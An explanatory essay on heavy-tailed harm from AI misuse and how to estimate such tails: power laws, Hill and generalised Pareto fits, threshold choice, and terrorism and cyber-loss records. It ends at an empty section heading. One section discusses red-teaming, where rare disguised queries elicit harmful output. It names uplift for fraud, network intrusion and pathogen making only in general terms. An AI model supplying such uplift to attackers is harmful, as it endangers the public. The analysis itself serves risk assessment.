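# Heavy-tailed harm from AI misuse and what it means for risk estimates, red-teaming and thresholds

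## What does it mean for harm to be heavy-tailed?

Harm is heavy-tailed when a few extreme events make up much of the total. Most disease outbreaks, for example, fade after a handful of infections, but a single pandemic can kill more people than all the others combined. Deaths from falls are not heavy-tailed, because no single fall can noticeably change the yearly count, so last year's figure is a good guide to next year's. Much of ordinary statistics was developed for harms like these, and its tools, such as the average of past losses and the margin of error, can mislead badly when the tail is heavy.

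Harm from AI misuse may be heavy-tailed, like harm from epidemics. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse risks as those that arise when a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The system need not malfunction, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, following an instruction correctly does not prevent harm when the instruction itself is harmful. Misuse therefore differs from misalignment, in which the system's own behaviour departs from what people intended.

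Fraud is the everyday form of AI misuse. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes investment scammers who use AI to generate thousands of different conversations and to fake the voices of celebrities and chief executives. Breaking into computer systems takes more skill, because the attacker must complete a chain of steps and failing any required step ends the attack. AI agents can now carry out such steps. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the agents' progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network as evidence. In the gravest example, someone who wants to release a dangerous pathogen but lacks the training to make one turns to a model for the expertise. Anterola and colleagues applied their method to this case too, and concluded that the evidence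 was too thin to support a number.

### How often and how large

Frequency is the number of harmful events per year. Severity is the size of one event, in deaths, money or records lost. The FBI's figures for AI-related complaints in 2025 illustrate how far the two can come apart. Victims filed 1,764 complaints of extortion and lost $2.9 million, or about $1,700 each. They filed 4,356 complaints of investment fraud and lost $632 million, about $145,000 each. Investment fraud was two and a half times as frequent and nearly ninety times as severe. (Strictly, a complaint records one victim, and a single criminal operation may lie behind hundreds of them. Severity depends on what the analyst counts as one event.)

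Risk models usually multiply frequency by severity. Anterola and colleagues compute expected harm per year as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average harm of a success. The first two terms give the frequency, and severity enters only through its average. This shortcut is reasonable as long as the average is stable. The average may be unstable when harm is heavy-tailed, and for the heaviest tails no finite average exists.

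Frequency and severity can move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of usage appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising, from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy to a growing number of wrongful-death suits. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed, but this is a forecast, and most of these cases are failures of AI products rather than misuse.

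### Exponential tails and power laws

The survival function is the probability that an event is at least as large as a given size x. What matters is how fast it falls as x grows. Under an exponential distribution, each fixed addition to x divides the probability by the same factor. Under a power law, each fixed multiplication of x does so. In symbols, for sizes above a tail start x_min,

S(x) = (x / x_min)^(−a)

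where a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means a heavier tail. With a = 1.4, an event ten times larger is about 25 times rarer, because 10^1.4 is about 25. With a = 0.74 it is only 5.5 times rarer. The factor stays the same whether the step runs from 10 deaths to 100 or from 10,000 to 100,000. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* contains a proof that no other distribution has this property, which goes by the name "scale-free".

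Suppose every attack of a certain kind kills at least ten people. The table compares three invented severity distributions for such attacks. The exponential and the power law with a = 1.4 both have a mean of 35 deaths.

| Attacks that kill at least | Exponential | Power law, a = 1.4 | Power law, a = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 1 in 37 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 5.5 |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 160 quadrillion | 1 in 630 | 1 in 30 |
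| 10,000 people | less than 1 in 10^173 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 166 |

At 100 deaths, the exponential and the a = 1.4 power law are close enough that an analyst with a few dozen records might well fail to tell them apart. At 1,000 deaths, their probabilities differ by fourteen orders of magnitude. The worst 1 per cent of attacks also account for a larger share of all deaths under the power law, 27 per cent compared with about 4 per cent under the exponential with the same mean. With a = 0.74, that share approaches 100 per cent as the number of attacks grows.

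A terrible year of heavy-tailed harm usually comes from one event, rather than from the run of bad events that makes a terrible year when harm is thin-tailed. Taleb (2020) illustrates the difference in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. If two people picked at random have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is close to $35,999,000 and $1,000.

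A distribution is heavy-tailed if its large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential, and power laws are one family of such distributions. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) note in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* that a power law usually applies only above some minimum size, which is why the formula includes x_min. Analysts choose x_min when they fit the power law to data.

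Clauset and colleagues, like many others, report the density exponent α, which describes how the probability of an event of about size x falls as x grows. The survival function adds up the density over all sizes from x upwards, which lowers the power by one, so α = a + 1, where a is the tail exponent. An α of 2.4 and an a of 1.4 therefore describe the same tail. Taleb, however, writes α for the tail exponent itself, and a reader who confuses the two conventions will think a tail is much lighter or heavier than it is.

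### When averages fail

For a power law, the mean is infinite when a is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite when a is 2 or less. The mean is calculated by weighting each size by its probability, and when a is 1 or less, the probabilities fall too slowly to offset the growing sizes. The variance depends on the square of the size, so the probabilities must fall faster for it to be finite. Clauset and colleagues put the typical density exponent between 2 and 3, which corresponds to a between 1 and 2, where the mean is finite but the variance is infinite.

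Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that when a distribution has an infinite mean, the average of any sample is still finite, but it varies enormously from one sample to the next and is occasionally huge. It is therefore no guide to what another sample would give. The average also tends to grow as the record gets longer. The largest of n events typically grows in proportion to n^(1/a), and when a is below 1 the largest few events dominate the sum. With a = 0.74, a record ten times as long has an average roughly 2.2 times as high, and this growth continues however long the record gets.

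War is an older example. Newman's fit to 119 wars between 1816 and 1980 gave a density exponent of 1.80, or a = 0.80, for battle deaths relative to population, which implies an infinite mean. Real harm always has a cap, the largest amount that is physically or economically possible, and a distribution with a cap has a finite mean. No war, for example, can kill more people than are alive. The formula gives an infinite mean only when it is extended past the cap. But when a is below 1, the mean depends heavily on where the cap lies, and the data seldom reach anywhere near it.

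When a is between 1 and 2, the average settles down eventually, but slowly. Halving its error takes about eleven times as many observations when a = 1.4, compared with four times as many under thin tails. In Taleb's comparison, an average that needs 30 observations under a normal distribution needs about 8,600 under a one-sided stable distribution with a = 1.375 (most stable distributions have power-law tails). He puts the number at around 10^11 for tails like the one behind the "80/20 rule", in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land. The usual margin of error doesn't apply, because it requires a finite variance, which these heavy-tailed distributions don't have.

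The errors also tend to be underestimates. Taleb notes that 92 per cent of observations in that same 80/20 distribution fall below the true mean. A short record of harm will usually understate the average harm, because the extreme events that largely determine that average have not yet happened.

### The lognormal, the main rival

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows the normal, bell-shaped curve. The lognormal is heavy-tailed in the broad sense, but its mean and variance are always finite. A power law's survival function is a straight line when it is plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, while a lognormal's bends gradually downwards. The bend can be very hard to see over a limited range.

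If deaths per event follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 10, and their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, events with at least 100 deaths are 4 times rarer than events with at least 10. The next three tenfold increases make events 12, 39 and 134 times rarer, whereas under a power law the factor would stay the same. Someone whose records covered only 100 to 10,000 deaths could fit a straight line reasonably well on a log-log plot and report a power law with an exponent a of about 1.3. Extending that line to a million deaths would greatly overstate the danger.

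A lognormal is not necessarily good news. Taleb describes it as a distribution that "cheats and fools us", because it behaves like a thin tail when its variance is low and like a very thick one when its variance is high. The choice between the two curves may hardly matter to an insurer or a regulator concerned with losses inside the range of the data. But it matters a great deal for events larger than any on record, which are the main concern with biological misuse.

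### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats an attacker's effective capability as a function of the person's own ability, the AI's ability, and access to outside resources such as tools and information. Using AI may not increase that capability. An unreliable model can waste a novice's time, and an expert may gain nothing from advice they already know.

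Uplift is hard to observe because measuring it requires knowing what the attacker would have done without AI. A fraud victim can report that a scammer used a cloned voice, but not how much the same scammer would have stolen with an ordinary phone call. Losses labelled "AI-related" can therefore include losses that would have happened anyway. Anterola and colleagues model uplift as harm with AI minus baseline harm. In their model, AI can change the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm per success, but only the last directly affects severity.

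### Two tails that people confuse

"Tail risk" in AI safety can refer to two different things. The tail discussed so far concerns severity across events. A few attacks are far larger than the rest, and the number of victims may range from one to millions. Safety testers work with another quantity, the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query makes a model produce a specified harmful output. Nearly all queries may have a negligible chance of producing the output, while a handful, perhaps cleverly disguised, succeed half the time.

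That second distribution can be extremely lopsided, and rare queries may account for most of the failures. But because a probability cannot exceed 1, the distribution always has a finite mean and a variance of at most a quarter. Taleb makes the same point about forecasters' accuracy scores, which stay between 0 and 1 and so have thin tails even when the losses at stake do not. When red-teaming, testers can still use extreme value theory to estimate how bad the worst of many queries will be, but the result does not measure deaths or dollars.

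The queries most likely to elicit harmful output need not be the ones that lead to the most severe harm, either. A query that yields a persuasive phishing email nine times in ten is at the far end of the elicitation distribution, but the resulting harm may be one stolen password. A tester who tries a query a thousand times will probably miss a usable step towards a weapon that appears once in a million attempts, yet that step could contribute to an event at the far end of the severity distribution. Elicitation probability mainly affects how often attackers get help, while the damage they then do depends on the target, the defences and the attackers' own resources.

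### Why analysts borrow from older harms

There is very little data on losses from AI misuse, which makes it hard to plot their distribution. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition was the first to count losses from AI-related scams, and the FBI's table of complainants over 60 marks the AI label as "not captured" for 2023 and 2024. One year of data, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, is unlikely to include an event that happens once in thirty years. The published tables also give only totals for each type of crime, which don't show how losses were spread across individual victims.

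The count is doubtful even within that year. AI-related losses made up $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud, and the FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. For AI-related ransomware, the table lists 16 complaints and a loss of zero dollars. The FBI's ransomware figures normally leave out lost business, wages and repair, and some victims report no amount. Reported losses fall far short of estimated ones in cybercrime generally. Anterola and colleagues adopt an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, against $16.6 billion reported to the FBI in 2024. The two figures differ in geography and in what they include, so the ratio of thirty exaggerates the under-reporting, but a tail fitted to reported losses alone would still be based on a poor sample.

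Databases of AI incidents cover more than fraud, but *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) observes that AI harm data are typically ordinal, meaning they rank harms by severity without measuring them. Ranks allow some comparison of how concentrated different harms are, which the paper attempts with incident data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A tail exponent can't be estimated from ranks, though, because it depends on how many times larger one event is than another.

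Where there are no events to count, expert opinion can partly substitute for data. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured survey of experts, in which 272 specialists judged how severe various AI risks would be and how likely catastrophic harm was between 2025 and 2030. These judgements are useful, but they are beliefs about the tail held by people who have observed no more of it than anyone else.

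So analysts use exponents from harms with longer records, such as terrorism, data breaches, epidemics and war, as a stand-in. This assumes that harm from AI misuse has a similar tail, which no existing dataset can test. The old records describe attackers who worked without AI, and the limits on their skill, labour and money may partly explain why the largest events were so rare.

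## How is a tail fitted, and how is the fit checked?

The exponents that analysts borrow from terrorism, epidemics and data breaches are estimates that depend heavily on the fitting method. Two people with the same list of events can get exponents on opposite sides of 1, and so disagree about whether the average harm is finite. Many researchers now use a procedure that Clauset and colleagues put together to replace an older, simpler method. Some analyses still use the older method, and its errors can be large enough to reverse the conclusion.

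### Straight lines on log-log plots

The older method plots a histogram of event sizes with logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law forms a straight line on such a plot, so the analyst fits a line to the points by least squares (minimizing the sum of squared vertical distances) and estimates the exponent from its slope.

Simulations can show how far off a fit is, because the true exponent is known. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, drew 10,000 values from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5, or a = 1.5, and repeated the experiment fifty times. Fitting a line to the full histogram gave an average a of 0.59, and fitting one to a histogram with logarithmic bins gave 0.78. Maximum likelihood, which Clauset and colleagues recommend, gave 1.50. A harm with a = 1.5 has a finite mean, but an analyst using either line would have reported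 an infinite one.

The error comes from the far end of the histogram, where most bins hold one event or none. Zero has no logarithm, so the analyst must leave out the empty bins. The bins with a single event form a flat row. Least squares gives each of these bins the same weight as a bin with thousands of events, which flattens the fitted line.

Fitting a line through the survival function does better. In a similar test by Clauset and colleagues, again with a true a of 1.5, such lines gave estimates between 1.37 and 1.57, but their error bars were useless. Each point on a survival plot counts every event above it, so neighbouring points share nearly all their data, while the regression formula assumes they are independent. One fit gave 1.4869 with a stated uncertainty of 0.0003, more than forty standard errors from the true value.

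Nor does a high r², the usual sign of a good regression, count for much, since lognormal data produce one too. Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2019), in *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law*, add that the answer changes with the width of the bins, and that the fitted line need not describe a proper probability distribution at all. (A survival function must equal 1 at x_min. A regression line can cross that point at any height.)

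### The Hill estimator

The procedure of Clauset and colleagues has four steps. The analyst chooses x_min, the value where the tail starts, estimates the exponent from the events above it, tests whether a power law could plausibly have produced those events, and compares the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal. The exponent is easier to explain first, because choosing x_min involves estimating it many times.

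Maximum likelihood means picking the value of a under which the observed events would have been most probable. For a power law the answer is a short formula, known as the Hill estimator:

a = n / [ln(x₁/x_min) + ln(x₂/x_min) + … + ln(xₙ/x_min)]

Here n is the number of events at or above x_min. The formula works because, under a power law, ln(x/x_min) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/a, so one divided by the sample average of ln(x/x_min) estimates a. The standard error is approximately a/√n.

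Take five invented attacks, with x_min set at 10 deaths.

| Deaths | Deaths / x_min | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 300 | 30 | 3.40 |
| **Sum** | | **6.07** |

Dividing 5 by 6.07 gives a = 0.82, which implies an infinite mean. The largest attack contributes more than half of the 6.07. Without it, dividing 4 by 2.67 gives a = 1.50, which implies a finite mean. So whether the estimated mean is finite depends on a single attack. If that attack had killed 100 people instead of 300, a would be just above 1, which also implies a finite mean.

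Five events are too few to give much support to either figure. The standard error on 0.82 is 0.37, and an exact 95 per cent interval runs from 0.27 to 1.69. The estimator is also biased upward in small samples, which makes tails look lighter than they are. A result from Clauset and colleagues implies that the estimate averages n/(n − 1) times the true a, which is 25 per cent too high with five events. Correcting for this would lower 0.82 to 0.66. With fifty events, their rule of thumb for a reliable estimate, the bias is only about 2 per cent.

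### Choosing where the tail starts

Few harms follow a power law down to the smallest events, so setting x_min too low can produce absurd results. Some fits in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) start the tail at the smallest loss on record. For companies in the information sector that loss was one dollar, and maximum likelihood gave a = 0.09. Taken literally, this exponent implies that about one cyber loss in twelve exceeds a trillion dollars. Setting x_min too high is a milder mistake, which discards usable events and makes the estimate of a less certain.

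Clauset and colleagues choose x_min by trying every observed size. For each candidate, they estimate a, draw the fitted survival function, and find the largest vertical gap between it and the survival function of the data, called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. They keep the candidate with the smallest distance. If a candidate is too low, the data include events that don't follow the power law, which widens the gap. If it is too high, few events remain, and chance alone widens the gap.

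In their simulations, the error in the estimated exponent grew quickly as x_min was set further below its true value, but slowly as it was set further above, so it is safer to set x_min slightly too high. They also needed about 1,000 events in the tail to locate x_min well, though they had made the test deliberately hard. Many records of harm contain far fewer events than that.

Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, examined how the method behaves when the data follow a power law exactly, so that the best choice is to keep every event. In large samples, the procedure discards more than a quarter of the events about 25 per cent of the time, and more than half of them 8 per cent of the time. The typical error in the exponent is 33 to 37 per cent larger than it would be with all the data. Because the formula a/√n treats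 x_min as known in advance, confidence intervals that should miss the true exponent 5 per cent of the time missed it more than 8 per cent of the time.

*Powerlaw* (2013), which describes a widely available software package, notes that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is insensitive to differences in the far tail, where both survival functions are close to zero. This is a further weakness, because the far tail matters most for harm. The Anderson-Darling distance gives the tail more weight, but Clauset and colleagues found that it set x_min too high by a factor of ten or more.

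No other method of choosing x_min has fully replaced the Kolmogorov-Smirnov method. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) reports that it performed better than a method that minimises the expected error in the exponent. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than forty procedures and found none that was best for every distribution. They doubt that a right answer exists, since most data pass gradually into their tail and have no "correct threshold". It is therefore sensible to report the exponent a for a range of x_min values. If a changes from 0.8 to 1.5 as x_min moves from 10 deaths to 20, it is a poor basis for a risk estimate, whichever x_min the software selects.

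### Testing the fit and comparing rivals

The Hill estimator returns a tail exponent for any list of positive numbers, even if they don't follow a power law. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) illustrates this with simulated lognormal data. The estimator gives a finite tail exponent for these data, although a lognormal distribution doesn't have one. The analyst therefore has to test the fit separately.

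To test the fit, Clauset and colleagues generate many artificial records, each as long as the real one. They draw events above x_min from the fitted power law and events below it at random from the real data. They then fit a power law to each artificial record, with its own x_min and exponent, and compute the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the record and its fit. The p-value is the share of artificial records with a larger distance, meaning a worse fit, than the real record. They reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. Estimating p to two decimal places takes about 2,500 artificial records.

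The analyst refits each record because the original printed tables of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance assume that the curve was chosen before seeing the data. A curve fitted to the data lies closer to them than one chosen beforehand would. Goldstein and colleagues point out that anyone who uses the original tables with a fitted exponent will therefore reject the power law too rarely.

A high p-value is weak evidence for a power law when the record is short. For the five invented attacks, the largest gap between the data and the fitted power law is 0.165. A single event changes the survival function by 0.2, so no reasonable test would reject the fit. Even 100 events may be too few, because in simulations by Clauset and colleagues, samples of up to about that size from a lognormal and an exponential distribution typically passed as power laws.

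The last step is to compare the power law with a rival distribution fitted to the same events. For each event, the analyst takes the logarithm of its probability density under the power law and subtracts the logarithm of its density under the rival. The sum of these differences is called the log likelihood ratio. A positive sum favours the power law, and a negative one favours the rival. Because the sign could be due to chance, the analyst also uses the spread of the individual differences to estimate how much the sum would fluctuate by chance. If a sum of that size could easily arise when neither distribution fits better, the comparison is undecided. When Clauset and colleagues tested this method on simulated power-law and lognormal samples, relying on the sign alone misclassified an uncomfortably large share of the moderate-sized samples. Allowing "undecided" as an answer reduced the errors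 to a few per thousand. With real records of harm, comparisons between the power law and the lognormal are often undecided.

### Peaks over threshold

Hydrologists and insurers often take a different route, called peaks over threshold. They choose a high threshold u, keep only the events above it, and model the excess, which is the amount by which each event exceeds u. Belzile and Davison describe the theorem behind the method: for a very broad class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. Its survival function is

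P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, sets the weight of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with a = 1/ξ, so the mean is finite only when ξ is below 1. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential. If ξ is negative, the distribution stops at a maximum size, as harm with a cap must. When σ happens to equal ξ times u, the curve is exactly the power law that the Hill estimator assumes.

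The extra parameter allows the fit to give a ξ near or below zero, which the Hill estimator never allows. It also keeps the fit from changing when every event grows by a fixed amount. *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator* (2009) shows that such shifts cause systematic errors in the Hill estimator, and the five invented events show how large those errors can be. Suppose the figures are losses in millions of dollars, and a second database adds a standard response cost of $10 million to every event. The losses become 22, 25, 30, 50 and 310, the tail starts at 20, and a rises from 0.82 to 1.14, which changes the estimated mean from infinite to finite. The generalised Pareto fit doesn't change, because the excesses over the threshold are the same in both databases.

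The generalised Pareto distribution is more flexible than the Hill estimator, but it estimates ξ less precisely. Its standard error for ξ is (1 + ξ)/√n, compared with ξ/√n for the Hill estimator, according to the large-sample formulas in Belzile and Davison's review. For a = 1.4, where ξ is about 0.71, the generalised Pareto error is 2.4 times as large. With 25 events, its 95 per cent interval for ξ runs from 0.04 to 1.39, or from a barely heavy tail to one with an infinite mean.

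Belzile and Davison compared the methods on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, recorded between 1878 and 2016, and estimated the level that a day's rain should exceed once a century. Methods built on the generalised Pareto distribution gave very different thresholds, but their estimates of the level all fell between 108 and 125 millimetres. Estimates from methods built mostly on the Hill estimator ranged from 48 to 348 millimetres. This is a strong argument for the generalised Pareto distribution when the tail is light, as it is for rain in Padua. The argument is weaker for harm, because any harm with a tail index a below 2 has ξ above 0.5. In their simulations, the maximum-likelihood fits deteriorated once ξ reached 0.5, which they regard as rare in practice.

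### How the error grows with distance

A modest error in the exponent becomes a large error in the probability of an event far beyond the data. Suppose an analyst has 25 events above x_min and estimates the exponent a as 1.4, with a standard error of 0.28. The fitted chance that an event reaches 100 times x_min is 1 in 630. That chance is 1 in 174 if a is one standard error lower and 1 in 2,300 if it is one standard error higher, about a 13-fold range. A 95 per cent interval runs from 1 in 50 to 1 in 7,900, a factor of nearly 160.

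In general, one standard error either way spans a factor of (x/x_min)^(2a/√n). The table gives this factor for a = 1.4.

| Events in the tail | At 10 times x_min | At 100 times x_min | At 1,000 times x_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.6 | 13 | 48 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 400 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

These factors understate the uncertainty because they assume that the power law holds all the way out and that the analyst knew x_min beforehand. An estimate of 1.4 for a lies two standard errors above 1 only with at least 49 events. With fewer, the analyst can't rule out an infinite mean. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reports one fit to cyber damages that can't rule it out either. The 95 per cent interval for ξ runs from 0.55 to 1.37, which puts a between 0.73 and 1.8.

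The bootstrap can account for the uncertainty in x_min. The analyst draws events from the real record at random, with replacement, to make a new record of the same length, so some events appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then runs the whole fitting procedure on the new record, including the choice of x_min. After repeating both steps perhaps a thousand times, the analyst uses the spread of the resulting exponents to measure the uncertainty in the exponent.

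The five invented events have only 3,125 possible resamples, so every one can be checked. With x_min held at 10, 36 per cent of them give an a above 1, and most of those leave out the attack with 300 deaths. No resample can contain an attack worse than the worst on record, so a bootstrap run on a short record that happens to lack very large attacks will produce a narrow range around a wrong estimate.

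### Faults in the record

All of these methods assume that the list of events is complete and accurate. Real records contain errors, gaps and duplicates, which often affect the fit more than the choice of estimator does.

Death counts are whole numbers, but the Hill formula assumes a continuous scale. For whole numbers, Clauset and colleagues replace x_min with x_min − ½ in the formula, which works well once x_min is about 6 or more. In the five-event example, this correction lowers a only from 0.82 to 0.79. But when Clauset and colleagues applied the uncorrected formula to whole-number data that started at 1, they got a = 3.46 instead of 1.5. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) found that using an exact likelihood for whole numbers cut the typical error in the exponent from 0.46 to 0.02 for one family of simulated networks but raised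 it from 0.23 to 0.37 for another. Some sources publish only bands, such as "100 to 500 deaths", and *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* adapts the whole procedure to such figures.

Rounding matters more among the largest losses. Peters and colleagues warn that recorded cyber losses of a billion dollars or more tend to be rounded and vague, and that the companies may never pay them in full. Decimal points can also be misplaced. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* excludes 583 damages below €20, which it attributes mostly to this mistake. Errors among the smallest losses hardly matter, because those losses fall below x_min. But a misplaced decimal point in the largest of the five invented events would turn 300 into 3,000 and lower a from 0.82 to 0.60.

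An analyst who distrusts the largest event would be wrong to delete it, because deletion treats the event as if it had never happened. Peters and colleagues use a trimmed Hill estimator, which ignores the exact size of the top events but still counts them as larger than the rest. For the five invented events, it treats the worst attack as having killed at least 40 people and gives a = 0.99. Deleting the attack gives a = 1.50, which is a useful check on how much the estimate depends on that attack but a poor estimate of the tail.

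Small events are the most likely to go unrecorded. This is harmless if they lie below x_min, but if some lie above it, the tail looks heavier than it is. In the example, leaving out the attacks that killed 12 and 15 people gives a = 0.55. Raising x_min to a size above which the record is nearly complete fixes this, but leaves less data to fit. Missing details about recorded events are harder to correct for. Of the 132,126 cyber events in the database that Peters and colleagues used, only 3,792 had both a loss figure and the company details they needed. If companies are more likely to disclose some sizes of loss than others, the fitted exponent reflects that pattern of disclosure as well as the distribution of harm.

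Changes in reporting have the opposite effect when they reveal small events. If a new disclosure law turned up five more attacks with 12 deaths each, a would rise from 0.82 to 1.43 with no change in the attackers' behaviour. Belzile and Davison say analysts commonly either analyse each period separately or let the threshold vary over time. Both approaches need plenty of data. The FBI's label for AI-related complaints is so new that any trend in its first few years will partly reflect how victims and officials learn to use it.

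Finally, the standard errors assume that events are independent, but one software flaw can lead to hundreds of breaches, and one criminal group can run a series of frauds. If 25 events came from five campaigns, and the events within each campaign were nearly identical, they would hold about as much information as five events. The 13-fold range at 100 times x_min would then grow to more than 300-fold. As a precaution, analysts often keep only the largest event from each cluster. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, dependence over time had little effect on which threshold the methods chose, but it strongly biased the estimated size of rare extremes unless the analyst allowed for it. An analyst who checks only the exponent and the quality of the fit could therefore miss the problem.

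## What do the records of terrorism and cyber losses show?

Terrorist attacks and cyber losses are natural comparisons for AI misuse because both come largely from people who intend harm. Neither record separates out attacks that involved AI. A few enormous events dominate both records, and analysts who fit heavy-tailed distributions to the same data disagree widely about how often to expect such events.

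### Was 9/11 an outlier?

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a database kept by the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT). An attack on one target, in one city, on one day counts as one event, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 appear as three. The largest, in New York, killed 2,749 people. The 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and mid-2006 killed an average of 4.35 people each. Death tolls above 12 fitted a power law with a density exponent of 2.38, or a = 1.38.

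Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the New York attack was so improbable that it should count as an outlier. The next largest attack in their data, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500 people. Their version of the database held 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 killed at least ten people. For those 994 attacks, they estimated a = 1.4, with a standard error of 0.1, and the power law passed the test of fit (p = 0.40). The tests did not settle whether the power law fit better than a lognormal or a stretched exponential, whose tail lies between an exponential and a power law. They therefore calculated the probability of an attack as large as New York's under all three distributions.

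In a rough version of the calculation, with a = 1.4, an attack that kills at least ten people has about a 1 in 2,600 chance (274.9^(−1.4)) of killing at least 2,749. Across 994 such attacks, the expected number that deadly is 0.38, which gives a 32 per cent chance of at least one in forty years.

The full version uses the bootstrap to allow for uncertainty in a and x_min. Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack first, so that it could not affect its own estimated probability. They then drew 10,000 resampled records from the remaining attacks and refitted the tail to each one. For each fit, they calculated the chance that at least one attack in a record of this length kills 2,749 people or more. The average of the 10,000 chances is the estimate, and their spread gives the interval.

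| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, x_min chosen each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, x_min fixed at 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential, x_min fixed at 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal, x_min fixed at 10 | 11% | 6–17% |

The first interval is the widest because the tail was estimated to start at 4 or 5 deaths in about 15 per cent of the resampled records, and it was heavier in those records (average a = 1.21). Clauset and Woodard set 1 per cent as the chance below which they would call the attack statistically unlikely. Every model gave a chance well above that, so Clauset and Woodard concluded that the size of the attack needs no special explanation.

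They checked the result against the Global Terrorism Database, which uses a broader definition of terrorism and lists 38,255 deadly attacks from 1970 to 2007. The best fit was a = 1.91 above 39 deaths, a much lighter tail, and the power law failed the test of fit. They suspect that rounded death counts such as 100 and 200 caused the failure. The estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack was nevertheless higher, at 53 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 85 per cent. This database holds nearly three times as many attacks, and many of its resampled records gave values of a near 1.4, both of which raise the estimate.

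### International attacks and unconventional weapons

The overall exponent covers kinds of attack with very different tails. International attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, make up 12 per cent of the RAND-MIPT data that Clauset and Woodard used. Their tail starts at a single death and has an exponent a of about 0.93, which implies an infinite mean. Using these attacks alone, Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of a 9/11-sized event at 48 per cent.

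That is higher than the 35 per cent for all attacks together, which can't be right, since the total includes international attacks. Clauset and Woodard note that the two intervals overlap, but the discrepancy still illustrates a problem with pooling different kinds of attack. The most numerous attacks largely determine the exponent of a mixed record, even though the group with the heaviest tail produces most of the very largest events.

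The comparison between international and domestic attacks is also flawed because it partly compares two periods. The database recorded mainly international attacks before 1998 and both kinds afterwards, so Clauset and Woodard used the earlier period to represent international terrorism. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch had already found that the value of a rose from around 1.0 to around 1.5 when the coverage changed. Part of the difference between international and domestic attacks could therefore reflect changes in terrorism over time, or in how the compilers selected events.

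Results also differ by weapon. The exponents in the table come from Clauset, Young and Gleditsch and cover deaths and injuries combined, while the chances come from Clauset and Woodard and cover deaths alone.

| Weapon | Attacks | a | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Fire | 133 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Other, unconventional or unknown | 1,000 | 1.17 | 6% |
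| Firearms | 4,603 | 1.37 | 12% |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 1.52 | 37% |
| Knives | 254 | 1.6 | 1% |

Explosives have one of the lightest tails, but attackers use them so often that they carry the highest chance of a catastrophe. Chemical and biological weapons have the heaviest tail, yet the estimated chance of a catastrophe from them is low because attackers have hardly ever used them. That estimate would be too low if AI made such attacks more common.

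The exponent for chemical and biological weapons is very weak evidence. It is based on 19 attacks with about 5,200 casualties, and the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway accounts for 5,012 of them. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch warn that the Tokyo count is too high.

In small subsets, the estimate also depends heavily on the choice of x_min. For attacks in the wealthy countries of the OECD, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 3 per cent chance of a 9/11-sized attack when they used software to set x_min, and 23 per cent when they fixed it at ten deaths.

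### Objections from other statisticians

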